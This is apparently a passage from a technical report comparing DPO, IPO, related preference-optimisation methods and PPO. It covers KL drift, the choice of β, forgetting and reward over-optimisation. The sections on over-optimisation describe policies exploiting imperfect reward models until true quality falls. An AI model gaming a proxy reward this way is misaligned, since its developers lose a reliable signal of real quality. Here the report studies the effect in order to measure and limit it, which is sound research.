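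*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether the fall in the chosen response's probability matters, because its method partly reverses that fall. The method multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f, usually a little below 1, which weakens the downward push. In the one-parameter example, the update becomes 2 − 3f. With f = 0.95 it is −0.85, so the chosen response loses 1.7 instead of 2 and the gap grows by 0.85 instead of 1. With f = 0.6 it is +0.2, so the chosen response gains 0.4, but the rejected response gains 0.6 and the gap shrinks. The paper proves that, compared with an ordinary DPO step, the factor helps the chosen response when the two responses' gradients overlap positively. It reduces the gap when that overlap is smaller than the squared length of the rejected response's gradient. On UltraFeedback, the first condition held for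 71% of pairs and the second for 82%, so the trade-off is common but not universal.

DPO-Shift with f = 0.95 had a perplexity of 4.5 on held-out chosen responses, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so the chosen text was about 1.4 nats per token more likely. Scores on the chat test MT-Bench differed little, however. Llama 3-8B scored 6.44 with f = 0.95 and 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen 2-7B scored 6.88 with both. The best of the other settings reached 6.74 for Llama and 7.04 for Qwen, while f = 0.5 was clearly worse than DPO on both. DPO-Shift won more clearly when a judge model compared answers directly, but the judge was also told to reward closeness to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method that makes chosen responses more likely. For ordinary chat training, restoring the lost likelihood therefore seems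 to matter much less than the size of the fall suggests.

### What β controls

In reward-model RL, β sets the penalty per nat of reverse KL, whereas in DPO it sets how large the log-ratio gap between two labelled responses must be to fit the label. For the model to assign 95% probability to the labelled preference, σ(β × gap) must equal 0.95, so the gap must be 2.94/β. That is 29 nats when β = 0.1 and 294 nats when β = 0.01. The DPO loss does not penalise how far the policy moves to reach that gap.

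The weight in the gradient leads to the same conclusion. When a pair's gap reaches 29 nats, its weight at β = 0.1 has dropped from 0.5 to 0.05, so the pair has little further effect on the model. At β = 0.01, the weight is still 0.43. A small β therefore lets each pair keep changing the model for much longer, and usually leads to more drift, but only because the targets are further away.

### When the labels always agree

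A pair has a finite target gap only if labellers sometimes disagree about which response is better. Most datasets have one label per pair, so the loss −log σ(β × gap) keeps falling as the gap grows. A larger β makes the improvements shrink sooner, but they never stop. In the limit, the rejected response's probability goes to zero, however likely it was under the reference model.

Azar and colleagues criticised DPO in 2023 because, as Rafailov and colleagues summarise it in their 2024 paper, its sigmoid always rewards a larger reward gap, so the loss does not effectively enforce the KL constraint. The problem arises because the Bradley-Terry model converts a preference rate p into a reward gap of log[p/(1 − p)], which grows without limit as p approaches 1. Winning 100% of comparisons therefore implies an infinite gap, while winning 99% implies a finite one, even though the two rates differ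 little in practice.

The proposed remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the preference rate itself as the reward. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives the objective, in this report's notation, as the policy's average win rate against responses drawn from the data distribution, minus β KL(π‖π_ref). A win rate can't exceed 1, so the exact optimum has a finite gap even when all labellers agree.

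Take two responses, A and B, which the data contain equally often, and let A always win. Counting a response against itself as a coin flip, A's average win rate is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. The optimum has the same form as before, with the win rate in place of the reward, so the log-ratio gap is (0.75 − 0.25)/β, or 1/(2β). The IPO loss trains towards this number directly:

L_IPO = E[(log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β))²]

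A gap that is too large now costs as much as one that is too small by the same amount. With mixed labels, the squares balance at (2p − 1)/(2β). The targets at β = 0.1 are:

| Labellers who prefer the chosen response | DPO's target gap (nats) | IPO's target gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 29 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

The same β means different things in the two methods. Its meaning can also differ between papers on IPO, since Rafailov and colleagues' version has a target of 1/β.

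IPO limits only the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so the probabilities of both can still fall, as they did in Razin and colleagues' tests. Song and colleagues prove that IPO also needs global coverage. In experiments, models trained with IPO drifted less than those trained with DPO, but IPO has not clearly improved quality. A 2025 paper on choosing β reproduces benchmark results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in which IPO had a length-corrected win rate of 35.6% on AlpacaEval 2, below DPO's 40.3%, but a higher MT-Bench score, 8.3 against 8.0.

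A reward model trained on the same labels is subject to the same pull, but two measures may limit its effect more than in DPO. First, developers can clip the reward model's scores. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the exact optimum changes the log-probability gap between the responses in any pair by at most 20 nats. Second, they can stop training the reward model when its accuracy on held-out pairs levels off and still run RL for as long as they like. In DPO, one training run both fits the labels and moves the policy, so stopping early limits both.

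### Choosing β and the reference

Because β sets a target instead of a price, the best value has to come from experiment. Liu and colleagues varied it for two 7-billion-parameter models, starting from SFT versions of Mistral and Tulu 2 and training on UltraFeedback. Scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one of its own:

| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
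|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | Degenerate text |

The best values of β, 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu, were well below the 0.1 that the developers of both model families had used. Halving these values lowered Mistral's score by about four percentage points and left Tulu worse than before DPO.

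A small β helps the policy overturn the reference model's ranking of two responses. Suppose the reference favours the rejected response by 40 nats. At β = 0.1, training until DPO's preference probability for the chosen response reaches 95% closes only 29 nats of that gap. The implicit reward then ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Liu and colleagues found that at β = 0.1, Mistral's implicit reward ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, but the model gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 50%. At β = 0.01, the figures were 75% and 61%, but the probabilities of a few tokens changed more drastically, and some of these tokens became about 22,000 times less likely on average. Correct ranking also does not guarantee good text. At β = 0.005, the model ranked 70% of pairs correctly by probability but wrote worse answers.

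Removing the reference from the loss did not help. The best version without one scored 12.8% on Mistral, needed β = 100 and more than tripled answer length. Replacing the reference with a stronger model sometimes helped. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the Mistral model's best score rose from 16.3% to 20.3%. The same reference lowered Tulu's best score from 10.5% to 7.9%, and training degenerated at β = 0.1 or less. Llama-3-70B-Instruct raised Tulu's best score slightly, to 11.2%, but lowered Mistral's to 15.4%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the reference has to resemble the model being trained, since Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2. In these runs the reference was not the starting model, so the implicit rewards did not begin at zero and the loss did not keep the policy near its starting point. The best β was much higher, at 1.0 for both successful combinations.

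A single β may also suit some pairs better than others. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes ε-DPO, a method that chooses β for each pair. At each step, it estimates the policies that a slightly smaller and a slightly larger β would have produced, without training them. It approximates the smaller β by moving the current policy's token scores a little further from the reference's, and the larger β by moving them a little closer. It then compares the log-ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)], under all three policies. If the log-ratio rises steadily as β falls, the pair gets the smaller β. If it rises steadily as β grows, the pair gets the larger one. Otherwise β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. DPO already computes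 the scores this requires, so the method needs no extra passes through the policy or the reference model.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ε-DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 40.3% to 46.4%, and the score on Arena-Hard, another chat test, from 32.6% to 36.7%. The MT-Bench score stayed at 8.0. Two earlier methods, β-DPO, which adjusts β for a whole batch, and TR-DPO, which moves the reference during training, scored between 42.8% and 43.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Lee and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from other papers, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gain. In their own runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, ε-DPO beat DPO's best win rate. TR-DPO drifted further from the starting model and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL.

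β-DPO and ε-DPO adjust β in opposite directions. β-DPO raises β when the implicit rewards are far apart, on the theory that such pairs carry little useful signal and should be learned from cautiously. ε-DPO tends to raise β for pairs whose implicit rewards are close together. A higher β reduces the target gap but also multiplies the gradient, so these pairs affect the parameters more while their gap is small.

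## Measured drift and its relation to quality

KL measures how far a policy has moved, but not whether the move improved its answers. To see how drift relates to quality, researchers save a model at several points in training, or train it at several penalty strengths, and plot the quality of each version against its KL from the reference. As KL grows, quality usually rises and then falls. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether DPO or reward-model RL produces better answers at the same KL.

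### The 2023 sentiment test

The original DPO paper contains the best-known plot of this kind. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively from their first few tokens. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how well each policy did. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairings of the four, producing about 150,000 preference pairs.

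"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports 22 training runs across all the methods it compares, with target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO. It measures average reward and sequence-level KL on test prompts every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO was trained on the true reward and tuned further.

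The set-up suited DPO because the reference model had written the pairs, so the data covered the text it was likely to produce, and because a single classifier decided every label. The result shows that DPO can trade KL for reward very efficiently under those conditions. It is weaker evidence about how DPO performs on preference pairs written by another model.

The same paper's larger experiments did not measure KL. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. The labelled Reddit summaries came from a different but similarly trained SFT model, so coverage was probably good here too.

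### Over-optimisation in reward-model RL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes when a policy is trained against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called "gold" scores, to pick the better response in each comparison. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. They then used PPO to train a policy against a smaller model and tracked the gold score.

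The gold score rose and later fell. It fitted the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

Here α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at a KL of 20 nats with a gain of 1.8.

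The formula also implies that the curve has the same shape around its peak whatever the values of α and β:

| KL, as a multiple of KL at the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |

A developer who stops at a quarter of the best KL therefore loses much less than one who goes to four times the best KL. (The formula can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

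Larger reward models had a smaller fitted β and about the same α, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a larger KL. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 doubles the KL at the peak, to 41 nats. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most runs. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on the KL that the policy had reached. The penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would have done. It also raised the score from the smaller reward model at a given KL, without a matching gain in the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

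They also ran best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. Part of the difference is that a policy can drift without affecting reward, like the earlier policy that switched to French. Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use KL to compare how much different algorithms have optimised. That warning also applies to plots of DPO against PPO.

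### How much drift the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they had no simple formula for the relationship. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

In their theoretical model, responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. If the reference is equally likely to write any of n responses, a policy that always chooses the best one has a KL from the reference, K, of log n and gains about σ√(2 log n), the most possible for that KL. The gain is also limited by the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and the labels carry no information about any others. If a share p of those responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain cannot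 exceed about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Once K passes log(2pM), more drift cannot increase the gain. Ten times as much data raises that limit on K by only 2.3 nats.

They tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by the larger one. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence that returns diminish sharply than that the square root is correct.

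Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted responses sampled from a fixed reference model instead of training a policy. This uses KL much more efficiently than PPO does, so their formula is a poor guide to the exact KL target for an RL run. It does suggest that a small preference dataset calls for a tighter KL limit, and that the limit loosens only slowly as the dataset grows.

### Over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC

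DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, yet its quality curve has much the same shape as that of reward-model reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. In SLiC, the loss doesn't fall further once the gap between preferred and rejected summaries reaches a set margin. They tried seven values of β for each method and size, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the summaries in the dataset.

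Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, win rates rose with KL and then fell. With a small β, which allows a larger KL, most of the 6.9B models reached their best win rate after only a quarter of one pass through the data. After that, KL kept growing and quality declined. For the same β, IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO or SLiC and over-optimised less. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no decline.

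The smallest model, at 1B parameters, did worst: at the same β, it drifted much further than the larger ones and started to over-optimise almost at once. Response length also explained more of its implicit reward, which suggests that a weaker model relies more on simple features of the data. DPO with an added length penalty over-optimised too, so length does not fully explain the problem.

Gao and colleagues' formula, with win rates in place of gold scores, fitted these curves well. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL fitted about equally well, so the data confirm the rise and fall in win rate but not the particular formula. Each setting had only one training run. Smaller checks with Gemma2-2B on Anthropic's dialogue data showed the same pattern for DPO and SLiC.

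The only reliable way to find the peak in win rate is to generate answers during training and judge them. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking labelled pairs had a clear relationship with win rate.

### Importance-sampled DPO

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the problem to where the pairs come from. If ρ is the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the DPO loss is approximately

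0.69 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

while ρ is small. The second term favours a wider gap, and the third resists it. On pairs that the current policy has just written, the third term pushes the policy in the same direction as a reverse-KL penalty would. On pairs from the reference model, it does so only while the policy is still close to the reference.

Their remedy is to weight each pair by how likely the current policy would be to write it. The weight is

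w = min(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) × π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x), ε)

and it multiplies the pair's DPO loss. (The paper's formula prints a maximum, but its description requires a minimum.) Without the cap ε, the weighted loss would equal, on average, the loss on pairs sampled from the policy, provided that the two models can write the same responses. In practice a few pairs would then have enormous weights, so the cap is necessary. The best value in their tests was about 2.7.

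The weights also slow training as the policy drifts. If both responses in a pair have lost 3 nats of log-probability, the pair's weight is e⁻⁶, or 0.0025, so it has almost no further effect. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio fell during training, and they compare the result to early stopping.

Importance-sampled DPO was tested on Llama-3.2-3B with Reddit summaries and a gold reward model. At β = 0.01, ordinary DPO, DPO with an SFT term and DPO with a length penalty all peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. Importance-sampled DPO kept its quality, and its drift levelled off at a KL of about 30 nats (√KL of about 5.5). χPO also avoided the decline. At β = 0.1, importance-sampled DPO drifted further than the others but had a higher win rate, so its advantage isn't simply that it stays closer to the reference model.

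Gains on general chat were smaller. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the chosen responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the model scored 6.3%, DPO 5.8% and χPO 6.9%. The experiments did not include PPO. Weighting can't supply labels for new kinds of response, so the method probably limits the damage from drift more than it reproduces training on fresh samples.

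### Fresh and fixed pairs at equal KL

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares offline training on a fixed set of labelled pairs with online training on new pairs sampled from the policy, at equal KL. Both versions used the IPO loss, which removes many of the differences between PPO and DPO. A preference model trained on the fixed set labelled the online pairs, so neither version had more human information than the other.

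Most of the policies had 770 million parameters, and a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters judged their outputs. On all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, the online version generally won more often at the same KL and reached a higher peak win rate. The advantage was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues searched over learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline version but used fixed settings for the online one, so poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

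Both versions over-optimised. The preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the preference model's training data, which partly explains the online version's decline.

Tang and colleagues then tested whether better coverage would close the gap. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This helped little except on the general chat dataset, where the offline version came close to the online one. Offline training on pairs written by the finished online policies barely improved on the SFT model, even though those policies gave much better answers. Offline training improved when the responses were close to what the starting policy would write. Larger policies did not remove the gap.

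### Benchmarks with mismatched data

Xu and colleagues found a large advantage for PPO in a setting very different from the sentiment test. They trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The SFT model had learned from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so the labelled responses did not match its own style of writing. Evaluation models from the dataset's developers scored the results, with helpfulness measured relative to those developers' own chat model:

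| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs where both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs where both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after the further SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

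Matching the starting model to the data raised DPO's safety rate by 16 percentage points. Removing pairs in which even the chosen response was unsafe raised both safety and helpfulness. Removing the pairs of safe responses made the model even safer but much less helpful, because those pairs carried the helpfulness labels. PPO needed none of these changes. It started from the same mismatched model, but its reward model scored the policy's own outputs.

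The contrast was starker on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The SFT version of CodeLlama-34B solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while DPO lowered it to zero and often produced meaningless code. DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while PPO's reward was the true one, obtained by running each new program on test cases. The comparison therefore shows the value of reliable feedback on fresh samples as well as the weakness of DPO on fixed pairs, but it does not test PPO with a learned reward model.

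Xu and colleagues give no KL figures for these benchmarks, so their results can't show whether DPO drifted further than PPO or moved a similar distance in a worse direction.

### Why the results conflict

Coverage explains part of the conflict. In the sentiment test, the reference model had generated every pair, and DPO won. On SafeRLHF, where the reference had been trained on other text, DPO lost badly. SFT on matching data closed part of the gap, but PPO remained far ahead. Tang and colleagues also found a gap on most datasets, even when they used shuffled pairs from every stage of an online run. DPO's lack of a constraint on the policy's own samples probably matters too, since HyPO added one and reduced KL and raised win rates with the same pairs.

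Tuning PPO can reverse its comparison with DPO. On the introductory programming problems in APPS, Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO scored 18.0%, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model. Normalising the advantages raised PPO's score to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. DPO with pairs sampled from the model scored 34.2%, above the first version of PPO but below both tuned versions. It is therefore plausible that better tuning would also have narrowed the gap in the sentiment test, where PPO trailed DPO even with the true reward. But tuning does not explain every difference between the methods, since the untuned PPO already scored 0.706 on Anthropic's dialogue data, well above DPO's 0.611.

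Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly changed where over-optimisation began, while Rafailov and colleagues found that small DPO models over-optimised much sooner than large ones. The results probably differ because Gao and colleagues kept the reward model the same when they changed the policy. In DPO, the policy is also the implicit reward model, so a smaller policy means a weaker reward model as well. Gao and colleagues' results show that weaker reward models lead to earlier over-optimisation.

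Model size can also affect how much PPO improves scores. On the introductory APPS problems, PPO slightly lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, from 30.0% to 29.4%, but raised that of the 34-billion-parameter model from 38.6% to 44.4%. A result from a small model may therefore not predict which method will do better on a large one. Of the experiments described here, only the sentiment test plots PPO and DPO on the same KL axis, and it used a 774-million-parameter model.

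## Training on the model's own samples, and what the model forgets

DPO and reward-model RL differ in where their training responses come from, as well as in how they keep the model near its starting point. Experiments that vary the source of the responses suggest that a model trained on its own samples tends to stay near that point even without a KL penalty, and to forget fewer of the abilities it had before training.

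### Why a model's own samples keep it close

RL can't reinforce a response that the policy practically never samples. Improvement has to come from shifting probability between responses that the policy already writes.

Suppose a model solves a maths problem by algebra 30% of the time and by trial and error 10% of the time, and gets it wrong 60% of the time. A developer samples many responses, throws away the wrong ones and trains the model to reproduce the rest. If the fit is perfect, the model now uses algebra 75% of the time and trial and error 25%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this policy has the lowest reverse KL from the starting model of any policy that is always right. That KL is minus the natural logarithm of the original success rate, here −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats.

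Training on someone else's correct solutions can move a model much further from its starting point. If those solutions all use trial and error, a model that copies them perfectly has a KL of 2.30 nats from the starting model. If they all use a method that the starting model would have written one time in a million, the KL is 13.8 nats. All three policies are always right, so they earn the same reward.

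An RL update that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is a small step towards the filtered distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues show that repeated filtering and refitting converges to the always-right policy nearest the start, even without a penalty. Their proof assumes a family of policies with a convenient geometry, which they acknowledge neural networks generally lack. It also assumes that each refit is nearly complete, which is not true of ordinary gradient steps. If the model in the example had a separate adjustable score for each of the three outcomes, small gradient steps would favour algebra, the more common correct method, because its score would rise faster. By the time 99% of answers were right, algebra would account for 95% of all answers and trial and error for 4%. The KL would be 1.02 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.86 for that success rate, so RL would end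 close to the nearest solution but not at it.

On-policy training also tends to stop changing the model once every sample is right and earns the same reward. The gradient of log π, averaged over a policy's own samples, is always zero, so with equal rewards the updates cancel out on average. Training on a fixed dataset keeps changing the model until it reproduces the dataset.

A learned reward model weakens this argument, because it gives different scores to equally correct responses. If it scores one way of writing out the algebra slightly above the others, the policy that maximises reward without a penalty writes that version every time. Sampling from the policy still makes it move gradually, but it need not end up near where it started. Most of the PPO runs in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's study of over-optimisation had no penalty, and they drifted far enough for quality to fall.

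### On-policy and offline training compared

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, one task at a time. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. The SFT runs used mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek R1 and chemistry solutions written by GPT-4o. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. Because the learning rate affects both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

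As performance on the new task improved, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply in the mathematics runs. Repeating the SFT runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters gave the same trade-off.

GRPO differs from SFT in another way too, since it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task:

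| Source of responses | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE samples from the policy and trains only on the correct answers. It behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. Both on-policy methods reached a given accuracy with a much smaller KL than the offline ones. The source of the responses therefore mattered much more than whether training included negative examples.

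SimPO is an imperfect stand-in for DPO. It compares a chosen and a rejected response, but its loss has no reference model:

−log σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) − 1)

SimPO's loss uses a fixed target for the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, wherever the model started. If we count a pair as mostly learned when the sigmoid reaches 95%, SimPO needs a gap of 3.9 nats here, while DPO with β = 0.1 needs the gap to grow by 29 nats from its starting value. When the starting model favours the rejected response by 40 nats, SimPO therefore has to move the gap by about 44 nats, more than DPO does. When the starting model already favours the chosen response by 40 nats, SimPO leaves the gap almost unchanged, but DPO still widens it by 29. The incorrect responses in the experiment also came from an outside model, whereas many DPO datasets contain responses from the reference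 model itself. The experiment therefore shows that negative examples don't prevent drift when a model trains on other models' text, but it doesn't measure how far DPO would have drifted.

### How well KL predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model, regardless of the training method. They measure this distance with the forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), averaged over prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and π is the model after it.

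The best evidence comes from a small image classifier trained to name any digit with the same parity as the one pictured, so any even digit counted as correct for a picture of a 2. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothes. A quadratic function of forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for reverse KL and only 58% for the best measure of change in the network's weights. For the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

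The preference for forward KL therefore rests on a three-point difference in a toy task, while the theorem about on-policy training concerns reverse KL. This mismatch matters less if the policy can be any distribution, because the same policy then minimises both directions for a given success rate. That policy keeps the starting model's relative probabilities among correct responses, and likewise among incorrect ones.

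A further test with the image classifier supports the idea that the target distribution matters more than the algorithm. The researchers calculated the fully correct labelling nearest to the starting model in KL and trained on it with ordinary SFT. The resulting model forgot less than the one trained with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for RL but a looser link with KL. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the SFT responses. For each run, the table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on the other tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests, in percentage points:

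| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

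The Llama model also became worse at ordinary conversation after SFT on Countdown, with its AlpacaEval win rate falling from 41.6% to zero. After GRPO, the win rate was 42.0%.

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. Models trained with plain REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's advantage calculation, learned less but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the on-policy data, not the penalty, kept forgetting low.

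For the two smallest models, Chen and colleagues also compared forgetting with forward KL and found a correlation of only 0.52, partly because they pooled three tasks with very different KL scales. SFT produced KLs of about 850 to 1,250 nats on Countdown and 9 to 48 on MMLU, yet the amounts of forgetting overlapped. Calculated separately for each task from the paper's figures, the correlation is about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for MMLU and Countdown. But each of these correlations is based on six points and mostly reflects the large difference between GRPO and SFT. KL is good at separating RL from SFT but much worse at ranking SFT runs. When they compared SFT on the 70B model's answers with SFT on the model's own answers, the version with the larger KL forgot less in four cases out of six.

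### Why the samples have to be fresh

The forgetting caused by Self-SFT, Chen and colleagues' name for training a model on its own answers, is hard to explain with the simple account. They sampled five responses to each prompt from the starting model and trained it on the correct ones. In the maths example, this same procedure leads to the nearest always-right policy, yet Self-SFT caused a lot of forgetting. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on MMLU this way, its average score on the other tasks fell by 34.6 points and its KL was 39 nats. With GRPO, the score fell by 0.3 points and the KL was 4 nats.

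The theory assumes a perfect fit to the whole filtered distribution, but Self-SFT trains repeatedly on a handful of samples. This probably causes forgetting because it keeps making those strings more probable after the model has learned the task, whereas fresh samples would let the updates cancel. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model was then less accurate on the new task, even with more training.

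Sampling again at the start of each pass through the prompts was enough to prevent most of the forgetting. This iterative version of SFT matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the new task and caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO. It also takes less compute than fully on-policy training because it generates responses in large batches instead of at every step.

Chen and colleagues use a simple model to explain why RL preserves old abilities, even though reverse KL has a reputation for abandoning modes. In their model, RL and SFT both pull the policy towards an optimal policy that has one cluster of responses for old abilities and another for the new task. RL minimises the reverse KL from the policy to that optimum, and SFT minimises the forward KL. When the simulated policy was a single bell curve, RL forgot slightly more than SFT, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old cluster compared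 with 0.64. When the policy began with two bell curves, RL moved one to the new task and left the other largely unchanged, while SFT lost 0.12 of the old overlap. The second simulation is probably the better guide to large language models, which have many clusters. But when the researchers moved the new task further from the policy's starting clusters, RL began to forget as well.

### On-policy training can still drift

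Even when a model trains on its own samples, the loss determines what it learns from them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, separated the effect of the data from that of the loss by testing self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen extra information, such as a worked solution. The model being trained, or student, writes the response, so the data are on-policy, and the informed copy, or teacher, supplies target probabilities for each token.

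Researchers trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. Self-distillation with a frozen teacher learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% on mathematics compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. A version whose teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each update, the fastest rate tested, collapsed to near zero after the third task. The model trained with GRPO finished above the starting model in every category, and its weights changed much less.

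In the maths problem, for example, a teacher that has seen a trial-and-error solution will push the student towards trial and error, even though algebra is just as correct. Wang and colleagues prove that the teacher's target is at least as far from the starting model, in reverse KL, as the nearest policy with the same success rate. The excess is the KL from the teacher's token probabilities to those of that nearest policy, summed over the tokens of a response. The theorem concerns the target, not the model that training produces, but the measured drift agrees with it.

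Results for distillation vary with the set-up. *DOPD* (2026), which proposes a different form of on-policy distillation, trained models in three stages on general, reasoning and coding data. It found that models trained with on-policy distillation forgot less than those trained with the alternatives. Wang and colleagues found that a stable teacher helps, so the choice of teacher may explain some of the disagreement.

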